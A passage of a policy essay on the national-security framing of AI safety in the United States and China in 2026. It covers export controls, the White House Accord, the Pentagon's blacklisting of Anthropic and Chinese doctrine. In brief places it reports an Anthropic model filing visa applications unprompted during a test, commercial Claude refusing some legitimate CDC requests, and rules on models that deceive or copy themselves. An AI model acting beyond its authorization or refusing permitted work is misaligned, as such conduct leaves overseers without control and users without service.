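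Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, since the law did not require them to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. When Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how officials could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". After that, the 30-day arrangement was still formally voluntary, but companies had little practical freedom to refuse it.

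Hoefer points out that officials haven't settled whether to restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, or to restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence assumes the narrower standard. A serious argument for the broader standard is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. The broader standard is also much easier to apply, since officials don't have to track every rival model, and Hoefer thinks this will draw agencies towards it. CAISI can already measure what models do, but no published rule links its findings to a restriction.

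### Where export controls reach

Export controls are the security agencies' main way of acting beyond American borders. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that these controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can trace a chip by its serial number, but they have no border crossing to watch when someone uses a hosted model. The model's developer can cut off a customer, but not once anyone can download the weights.

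BIS's enforcement is also uneven, and an administration may choose not to use its legal power to restrict exports. By July 2026, BIS had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, even though it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though later government statements name xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead. Amazon, whose warning had led to the Fable 5 controls, did not sign. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating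 ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its vice chairs include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a civilian consumer-protection agency, and Emil Michael, a senior official at the Pentagon, which had its own dispute with Anthropic. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. The task force told companies to report such behaviour and correct it at once.

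Critics feared that a security framing would push aside problems like a model filing visa applications on its own, which is a failure of control and involves no foreign enemy. Yet a body led by an intelligence chief took this one up. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force also commissioned a report on risks including "model control and accountability", and that Michael will build a system for companies to report incidents. The task force's first official meeting, in October, did not discuss any new laws or rules.

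The companies agreed to the Accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and will announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries the Reuters report, says one purpose of the controls is to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

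An outside auditor may find faults that a company would rather ignore. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline. The companies also hire the auditors themselves. Public companies choose their financial auditors too, but the law requires those audits and a federal oversight board inspects the audit firms. No such law backs the Accord, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make it binding.

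### What civilian regulators can compel

Two civilian AI laws already do more than most of the security measures, although some defenders of the national-security framing say that only national-security institutions can enforce safety measures.

| Measure | Legal force | What officials can learn | Whether they can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | Binding | Training, test results and security | No |
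| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | Whatever the company lets them test | No |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary | Up to 30 days' early access | No |
| Export controls on a model | Binding | What a licence applicant discloses | Only for foreign users |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | What companies choose to report | No |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Safety plans, model reports and serious incidents | No |
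| EU AI Act | Binding | Documents, test results and access to the model | Yes, within the EU |

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer can't abandon these duties as it could the Accord. But the law sets no standard that a model must meet, and a company with billions in revenue could afford the fines.

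State AI laws are also vulnerable to federal action. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, and notes that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

The EU AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can demand access to a model, order its withdrawal from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. These powers are too new to have much of a record. The Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, whether American or Chinese, so a civilian regulator can regulate foreign companies by controlling access to a large market. But the Act excludes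 military uses, and the Commission can do little about a model that a company in California uses only internally. The Commission also has no access to American weapons secrets that it could use to test models.

Civilian regulators in other industries can block products or pull them from use when a legislature gives them the power. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. In March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, and the aircraft stayed out of service in the United States for about 20 months. But the agency had let Boeing do much of the original safety certification, so its legal power didn't ensure close scrutiny.

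Civilian agencies can also handle secrets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power reactors and uses classified intelligence to decide what kinds of attack their guards must be able to repel. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helps regulate laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, while the FBI vets the people who handle the pathogens. In 2019 the CDC halted research on such pathogens at the Army's own biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick because of safety failures. Congress could give an AI regulator similar powers, and the regulator could ask the NSA or the nuclear-weapons laboratories to run the few tests that need classified knowledge.

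"Only" is therefore too strong as a claim about what institutions can do. It is closer to the truth about the United States in 2026, because Congress has created no such regulator and officials already had export law. Defenders can reasonably argue that dangerous models will arrive before Congress acts. But the improvised powers have gaps. For example, any American may use a model that the government considers too dangerous for foreigners.

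### Enforcement without a contest

Even if safety requires help from national-security agencies, that does not mean advocates must present it as a contest with China. An agency can test whether a model helps people break into computers without deciding which country should lead in AI.

The June 2026 order comes fairly close to separating AI security from competition with China. Its preamble mentions "global AI dominance", but it names no rival country. It directs agencies to find and fix software flaws, and prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. These measures would make just as much sense if China had no AI industry.

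The political connection to rivalry with China is harder to remove. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 largely because of concern about China, and without the act Lutnick would have needed another legal basis for his letter on Fable 5. Legislators may also fund CAISI more readily out of fear of China than out of concern about accidents. Defenders of the national-security framing can argue that safety now depends on powers that exist because of this rivalry. But in May 2026 the rivalry also gave the president a reason to reject a 90-day review.

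According to the Cairo Review, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has also suggested using an American lead to build an international system for safer AI that might include China. It would be modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. American security agencies would still have plenty of work under such a system, because someone would have to test the models and protect their weights.

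## When national-security agencies oppose safety limits

A government that can force companies to make AI safer can also punish them for safety limits it opposes. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift two limits on military use of Claude.

### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that attack without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the defence department used Claude and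 had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

At first the department did not seem to object to the limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military AI platform, the department asked to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous.

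In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it agreed by 5 p.m. on 27 February, and said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them.

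Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws on government supply-chain security. CGTN reports that no American company had publicly received such a designation before.

Even then, the department did not always act as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about draft contract wording and said the two sides were "very close". In April other officials were discussing how to use Mythos.

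### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The government argues that elected leaders and the law should determine how the armed forces fight, rather than a company's terms of service. Officers also need to know that a system they depend on will keep working. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If his account is right, a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission during an operation.

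Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

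Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A government lawyer quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) likewise warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

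The worry about refusals has some basis. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC, a legitimate user, until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service.

Anthropic's lawyer replied that if the government did not trust Claude, it could stop buying it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The lawyer's reply is a good argument against the designation, which went well beyond choosing another product. It doesn't settle the question of principle, because if a military depended on a few AI companies, their terms could still limit its options.

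The two sides may have disagreed more about who should rule out these uses than about the uses themselves. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman saying in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) asks why the limits mattered, since "any lawful purpose" arguably excluded both uses already.

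Under the government's wording, its own lawyers would probably decide what was lawful. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it did not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite its own directives. A contractual limit would have lasted until both sides agreed to change it.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found that the designation before her did not fit the underlying law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin stressed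 that the department could still choose another supplier, but she blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

A few days later, Michael said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The other designation, under a broader 2018 law, was still in force.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever their motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering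 prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

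On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, so at the start of December the department could still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling had removed the wider bans.

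In securitization theory's terms, Hegseth made a securitizing move against a safety limit, and his audience included the two courts, only one of which accepted it. The security label influenced the appeals court, which refused to suspend the designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during an active military conflict.

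The dispute is much weaker evidence about the race with China. The reasons the courts describe mostly concern trust and control over military operations, and a defence ministry with no Chinese rival could have given the same ones. Competition among American companies mattered more directly, because one company's limits cannot restrain a customer that can buy from another. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

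### How the dispute looked from China

Chinese state media covered the dispute fairly neutrally in English. China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026) and CGTN both treated the April decision as ordinary court news. CGTN quoted the acting US attorney general, Todd Blanche, saying that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". These reports are weak evidence of how Chinese analysts understood the case.

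Anthropic's dispute with the US government is evidence against the view that the company is simply an arm of the American state. But it also gives Beijing less reason to be reassured by an American company's promises about military AI, because the government may refuse to be bound by them. The second conclusion would probably matter more to a Chinese military planner.

### How urgency lowers safety standards

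Almost a year before the dispute, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that national-security arguments would make military AI less safe. Their argument starts from the idea of a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. Engineers cannot say whether a system is safe enough until society has decided how much harm it will accept.

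Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. His target for designers was at least a thousand times stricter. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks, and the public and its representatives should decide which were acceptable.

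Khlaaf and West argue that AI has no agreed safety thresholds, so AI companies and safety organisations have set their own. These groups say that America must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China, which makes delay look like the greater danger and persuades officials to accept systems that would fail an ordinary safety review. Terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" then lose their stricter engineering meanings, and a system can appear to meet a standard that nobody has applied. Once the armed forces depend on such systems, an adversary can exploit their flaws, so rushing to gain an advantage over China could leave America weaker.

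Khlaaf and West compare this with existing military practice. Under the Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers must eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest. Its 2012 edition sorts hazards by severity and likelihood, and requires higher-ranking officials to sign off on larger risks. It also calls for more rigorous work on software that controls dangerous equipment with less human involvement. A general-purpose language model is hard to assess this way because nobody can list everything it might be asked to do. Khlaaf and West add that military standards can influence civilian ones, so weaker rules for weapons might eventually affect hospitals or power grids.

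The historical comparison makes the US record look somewhat better than it was. Starr's figures were proposals for civilian power stations. The US government built and tested nuclear weapons largely in secret, and people downwind of the tests had no say in how much fallout was acceptable. Khlaaf and West show that a country can set strict standards during an arms race, but not that the United States always did so by democratic means.

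The 2026 dispute supports part of their argument and complicates the rest. A government in a hurry did press for fewer restrictions on an unproven technology. But the resistance came from Anthropic, a leading AI company with close ties to the safety movement, and its objection to autonomous weapons was nearly the same as theirs, that the models were not reliable enough. Justice Department lawyers came close to conceding this. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports the lawyers' argument that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. The lawyers were explaining why the Pentagon had to trust its supplier, but the same opacity is a reason to keep such models away from lethal decisions.

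### The loss of USS Thresher

Armed forces have their own strong reasons to want reliable equipment, since their people die when it fails. The US Navy's submarine programme is probably the best example. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving trial in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst and let seawater into the engine room. The reactor shut down, and the crew could not empty the ballast tanks quickly enough to surface. Before the trial, the shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's joints with ultrasound and found about 14 percent below standard.

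Within months the Navy had limited how deep its submarines could dive and begun a programme called SUBSAFE, which covers the parts that keep water out and those that help a flooded submarine surface. Builders must provide written evidence that each part meets its specification. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can approve an exception only if separate technical and safety authorities agree.

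The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Better designs and training must also have contributed to this improvement. The Navy achieved it while competing with the Soviet Union undersea, which shows that military rivalry does not have to lower safety standards.

SUBSAFE has limits as a model for AI. The Navy acted after a disaster that killed its own crew, and it knew how to tell whether a pipe joint was sound. SUBSAFE also does not restrict where a submarine may go or whom it may attack.

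Safety measures that might interfere with a weapon's use have met more resistance. American nuclear engineers describe their aim as "always/never", meaning that a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise. The two goals conflict because any lock or safety switch might fail and stop the weapon from working when ordered. In 1974 engineers at Sandia, a nuclear-weapons laboratory, warned that many older weapons lacked modern protection against accidents such as fires. Modifying or retiring them all took well over a decade, partly because the armed forces preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

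### Which kinds of safety these agencies support

National-security agencies have good reason to support protecting AI models from theft, because a stolen model would help an adversary and guarding its weights barely limits what the agencies themselves can do.

National-security agencies are also likely to support limits on misuse by others. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of Fable 5 because it considered Anthropic's safeguards too weak. Three months earlier, the Defense Department had punished Anthropic for restricting the military's use of Claude. The two decisions are consistent if the administration wanted the government to control who could use dangerous capabilities, though they seem contradictory if its aim was safer AI.

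Reliability also has support, but people can mean different things by it. An officer wants a model that obeys lawful orders and does not fail during a battle. Preventing a model from acting on its own initiative helps with this, so the armed forces should care about at least some forms of loss of control. To Anthropic, reliability also meant declining work that Claude could not yet do safely, but a military under pressure may regard such a refusal as a malfunction.

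The agencies are most likely to resist limits on their own use of AI. They are not always wrong to do so, since a private company has a weak claim to decide how an elected government defends the country. Legislators have a much better claim. Congress could ban mass surveillance with AI, or require a human decision before a weapon attacks, and either law would bind every supplier and the department itself. Safety advocates who rely on security agencies to enforce other measures would still need Congress to set these limits.

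## AI safety in China's national security doctrine

The Chinese Communist Party's security doctrine already covers technology, along with food, culture and much else, so the question of whether AI belongs under national security rarely comes up in China. In the United States, safety advocates have to persuade officials that it does.

### What the doctrine covers

Xi Jinping announced the holistic national security concept on 15 April 2014, at the first full meeting of the Central National Security Commission. The commission belongs to the Party rather than the government, and Xi chairs it. *Securitisation and Governance in the Xi Jinping Era* describes the commission as the main innovation in a set of reforms that helped the Party set security policy and check whether officials carried it out.

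China's concept of "comprehensive national security" started with 11 fields, among them military, economic, cultural and ecological security. Xi later added five more, including the security of China's overseas interests, according to The New York Sun's *Xi Tightens Grip on Chinese in Name of ‘Comprehensive National Security’*, which draws on research by the German think tank MERICS. The Diplomat (2025) counts AI among the newer threats the concept covers.

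China's national security doctrine ranks some kinds of security above others. *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper, describes an approach "centered on the safety of the people, grounded in political security". Political security means the Party's absolute leadership and the socialist system, and The Diplomat notes that protecting it is the "fundamental task". A Chinese official who invokes national security may therefore mean a danger to the Party's rule, while an American official usually means a danger to the country. A chatbot's answer about Chinese politics could endanger the Party's rule, as could a foreign navy.

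Chinese leaders also want security and development to support each other, so officials should neither promote a technology without controls nor let China fall behind. The Chinese text of the white paper lists dependence on others for some "key core technologies" among the country's security risks, alongside natural disasters and workplace accidents. The official English version omits the mention of dependence. Under this doctrine, American chip controls make China less secure, whatever their purpose.

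The white paper also opposes "overstretching the concept of national security". Chinese ministries made the same complaint about American trade restrictions in 2026. China's own concept of national security is broad, but Beijing objects mainly to pressure on other countries in the name of security. Its bans on exporting gallium and other metals are hard to reconcile with that objection.

### One word for safety and security

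Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Translators have to choose between them, and their choice can change what a policy appears to be about.

The official English version of the Party's July 2024 resolution on reform, Xinhua's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), mentions food and drug safety, "biosafety and biosecurity", cybersecurity and the safety of AI in two consecutive sentences. Chinese uses the word *anquan* for all of these. Translations differ even on the white paper's short definition of national security. The official translation has "the safety of the people", while Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* has "the people's security".

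DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates one heading in the 2017 AI plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, as "Establish an AI security supervision and evaluation system". In a comment on fortyeridania's LessWrong post *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017), the computer engineer Wei Dai retranslated the passage, using "AI safety supervision" instead. He thought the translators had written "security" throughout without considering each sentence's context. Neither word fits the whole passage, which covers state secrets and cybersecurity but also jobs, ethics and the testing of complex systems.

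The same plan calls for international study of "robot alienation". Dai guessed that it might mean robots developing alien values, which would make this an early official reference to loss of control. But the Chinese term usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation, and another commenter relayed a suggestion that it meant people losing their jobs to robots.

A change of translation can also look like a change of policy. Chinese leaders have said since at least 2018 that AI should be *anquan* ("safe" or "secure"), reliable and controllable. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's 2025 remarks about AI, notes that DigiChina translated the word as "secure" in 2018, while several of the contributors now use "safe". Translation can also hide a change. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but both names have the same natural translation in Chinese.

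*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) tried to measure what *anquan* means in AI policy. Guo and Zhang collected official texts from China, the United States and the European Union, mostly from 2023 to 2025, and looked for words that appeared within the same 15-word stretch more often than chance would predict. In the Chinese texts, "stability" had the strongest association with *anquan*, followed closely by "evaluation". The strongest associations with "safety" were "robustness" in the American texts and "health" in the European ones. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to govern different things, so even sincere attempts to coordinate would be difficult.

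Guo and Zhang's figures don't support such a strong conclusion. Of the 135 stretches of Chinese text that mention stability, 128 also mention *anquan*, but those 128 are less than 6 percent of all the stretches that mention *anquan*. Chinese officials therefore often discuss security without mentioning stability, though they seldom do the reverse. In the American texts, "robustness" occurs in only 15 stretches, about as many as a single use of the word would produce. Guo and Zhang also compare *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, with an English word that covers only safety. This difference alone could make the Chinese texts look more political.

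### How AI entered the doctrine

The 2017 plan made national security one of the purposes of developing AI. It also listed possible harms, including lost jobs, privacy violations and damage to social stability, and directed officials to focus first on employment and later on social ethics. The Ministry of Science and Technology was responsible for carrying out the plan.

The plan also recommended AI as a tool of control, saying it could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability. The Party therefore had, and still has, a security reason to promote AI as well as restrain it. In November 2025, Xi spoke to the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, about controlling the internet. In a note to its translation of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), the Center for Security and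 Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University judged that Xi saw AI more as a help to the Party's control than as a threat to it.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued binding rules for generative AI. Its interim measures of August 2023 cover services offered to the public. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) explains that providers must register any model that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before releasing it. They must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights.

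TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, added detailed requirements in 2024. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes passages that list incitement to subvert state power among the main risks. Under these requirements, providers should suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. They should also be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The quoted instructions on forbidden content are much more exact than those on loss of control.

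In a July 2024 resolution, the Party's Central Committee promised to set up oversight systems for AI safety. The promise is in the chapter on national security, in a paragraph that also covers disaster relief and workplace accidents. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) took it as a sign that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda, but the Committee did not specify which dangers it had in mind.

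TC260 and the national computer emergency response team were more specific in their AI Safety Governance Framework, published that September. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dangers it covers include help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, loss of human control, and misuse of open-source models. The September 2025 revision added "prevent loss of control" as a principle and called for more agreement on a joint response to the danger. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the revised Framework as non-binding guidance.

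Xi addressed AI safety on 25 April 2025, at only the second Politburo study session on AI. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But most of the report is about development. Xi told officials to win superiority in AI, master advanced chips and basic software, and build systems that did not depend on foreigners.

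Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* disagreed about how new Xi's remarks were. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called them his most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that safety got a whole paragraph, while documents at this level usually give it a sentence or two, but they thought Xi was stressing existing priorities. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since earlier statements, and noted that Xi did not mention large language models or AGI. Xi named no specific risk, so he could have been thinking of runaway AI, cyberattacks or political unrest.

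In February 2025, China's new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September, TC260 issued guidelines that sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues take the plan as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. That interpretation may be right, but the list also includes data security, so an item on it need not be as deadly as an earthquake.

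The national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. The next month, a government-affiliated research institute reported on tests of 15 Chinese models that write computer code and rated two of them high risk. Its concerns included how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code.

The 15th Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026. According to the Cairo Review, it provides for evaluating AI models and managing their risks throughout their life cycle, and for government purchases of computing services.

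Across these texts, the most specific references to catastrophic dangers are in guidance, while the detailed binding rules deal mostly with content:

| Text | Body behind it | Risks named | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | State Council | Jobs, privacy, ethics, social stability | Government plan |
| Interim measures, 2023 | Cyberspace Administration | Political content, discrimination, violations of rights | Binding |
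| Reform resolution, 2024 | Party Central Committee | None specified | Party instruction |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | TC260 and the computer emergency team | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, social harms | Guidance |
| Xi's remarks, April 2025 | Politburo | None specified | Party instruction |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | National legislature | AI security risks in general | Binding |
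| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | National legislature | AI risks over a model's life cycle | Government plan |

### Zeng on why Beijing securitizes AI

The political scientist Jinghan Zeng (2021) uses securitization theory in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* to argue that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. China's long-standing anxieties about its technology, the regime's need for security and tension between the great powers all encouraged this. Zeng warned that the approach could turn China inward and seriously harm the industry the government wanted to build.

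China's leaders need provincial officials and private companies to work hard on their priorities, and calling something a matter of security is one way to tell them how important it is. The leaders seldom need permission to break normal rules, which is what a speaker wants in the usual account of securitization.

Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that ChatGPT's success raised fears in China of losing ground in the competition with the United States and of a threat to the Party's ideology and rule. The government then regulated generative AI to preserve stability at home. This helps explain why the 2023 rules came from the internet regulator and gave so much attention to political content. It also complicates the argument that American security language intensifies the race, because Beijing saw ChatGPT as a security problem even though OpenAI had released it as a consumer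 product.

Later evidence supports Zeng's account of mobilisation better than his warning about the industry. In 2025, Xi called for drawing on the whole country's resources and stressed self-reliance. But Chinese models remain fairly close to American ones and many are open-weight, so the industry has not turned inward in the way Zeng feared. China's effort to replace foreign chips fits his warning more closely, although American export controls also encouraged it.

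The government has also given private companies considerable freedom. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum*, interprets Xi's approach as combining strong state support with an acceptance that the market is better at producing breakthroughs. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can steer AI companies through registration, standards and purchasing, and that taking over a leading company could drive away its best researchers.

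### What the doctrine helps and what it hinders

The doctrine has put loss of control on the state's agenda, and Chinese regulators have the power to address it. They can already require an assessment before a company offers a new chatbot to the public, which no American agency can do under a general AI law. If they wanted companies to test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons, they could add that test to an existing procedure.

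Zhang and colleagues propose that China require catastrophic-risk tests and frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to specific precautions if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Such policies would fit the first two stages of the country's emergency system, prevention and monitoring.

So far, Chinese regulations have focused mainly on political content, privacy and bias, according to Wagner and Zhou. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks under headings such as content safety, discrimination and reliability of service, but loss of control is not one of the headings. The 2023 measures cover only services for the public, so they do not apply to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

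Some Chinese organisations have gone further voluntarily. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to assess their models before release. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the framework, developers should take extra precautions when a model nears a "yellow line", and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release.

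Chinese safety work is harder for outsiders to trust because it is tied to the Party's own security. A foreign government could hardly accept an assessment as proof of safety if part of it tests whether a model upholds socialist values, even if the rest is good. Political tests also compete with other safety work inside companies, since a small safety team will probably concentrate on whatever the regulator checks.

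Lack of openness is a related problem. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results. American companies withhold safety evidence too, but METR could at least tell the public that Anthropic had made redactions. A Chinese evaluator would probably find it riskier to publish a finding that embarrassed the state.

Paul Triolo, another contributor to the *Forum*, saw Xi's call for independent chips and software as a direct response to American technology controls. Such self-reliance could also make it harder for the two countries to build shared verification tools if Chinese companies train models on hardware that foreigners know little about.

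So far, the doctrine has brought loss of control into official documents more than into rules that companies must obey. A binding requirement to test frontier models for loss of control, including models used only internally, would be good evidence of a change.

### When nearly everything is security

Calling AI a security matter is a much smaller step out of ordinary politics in China than critics of the national-security framing assume, since the Party deals with food safety and AI safety in the same paragraph. MERICS's *Xi's "Comprehensive National Security" Framework* calls this the "securitization of everything" and predicts that it will last. A security label this broad does little to identify which problems justify exceptional measures.

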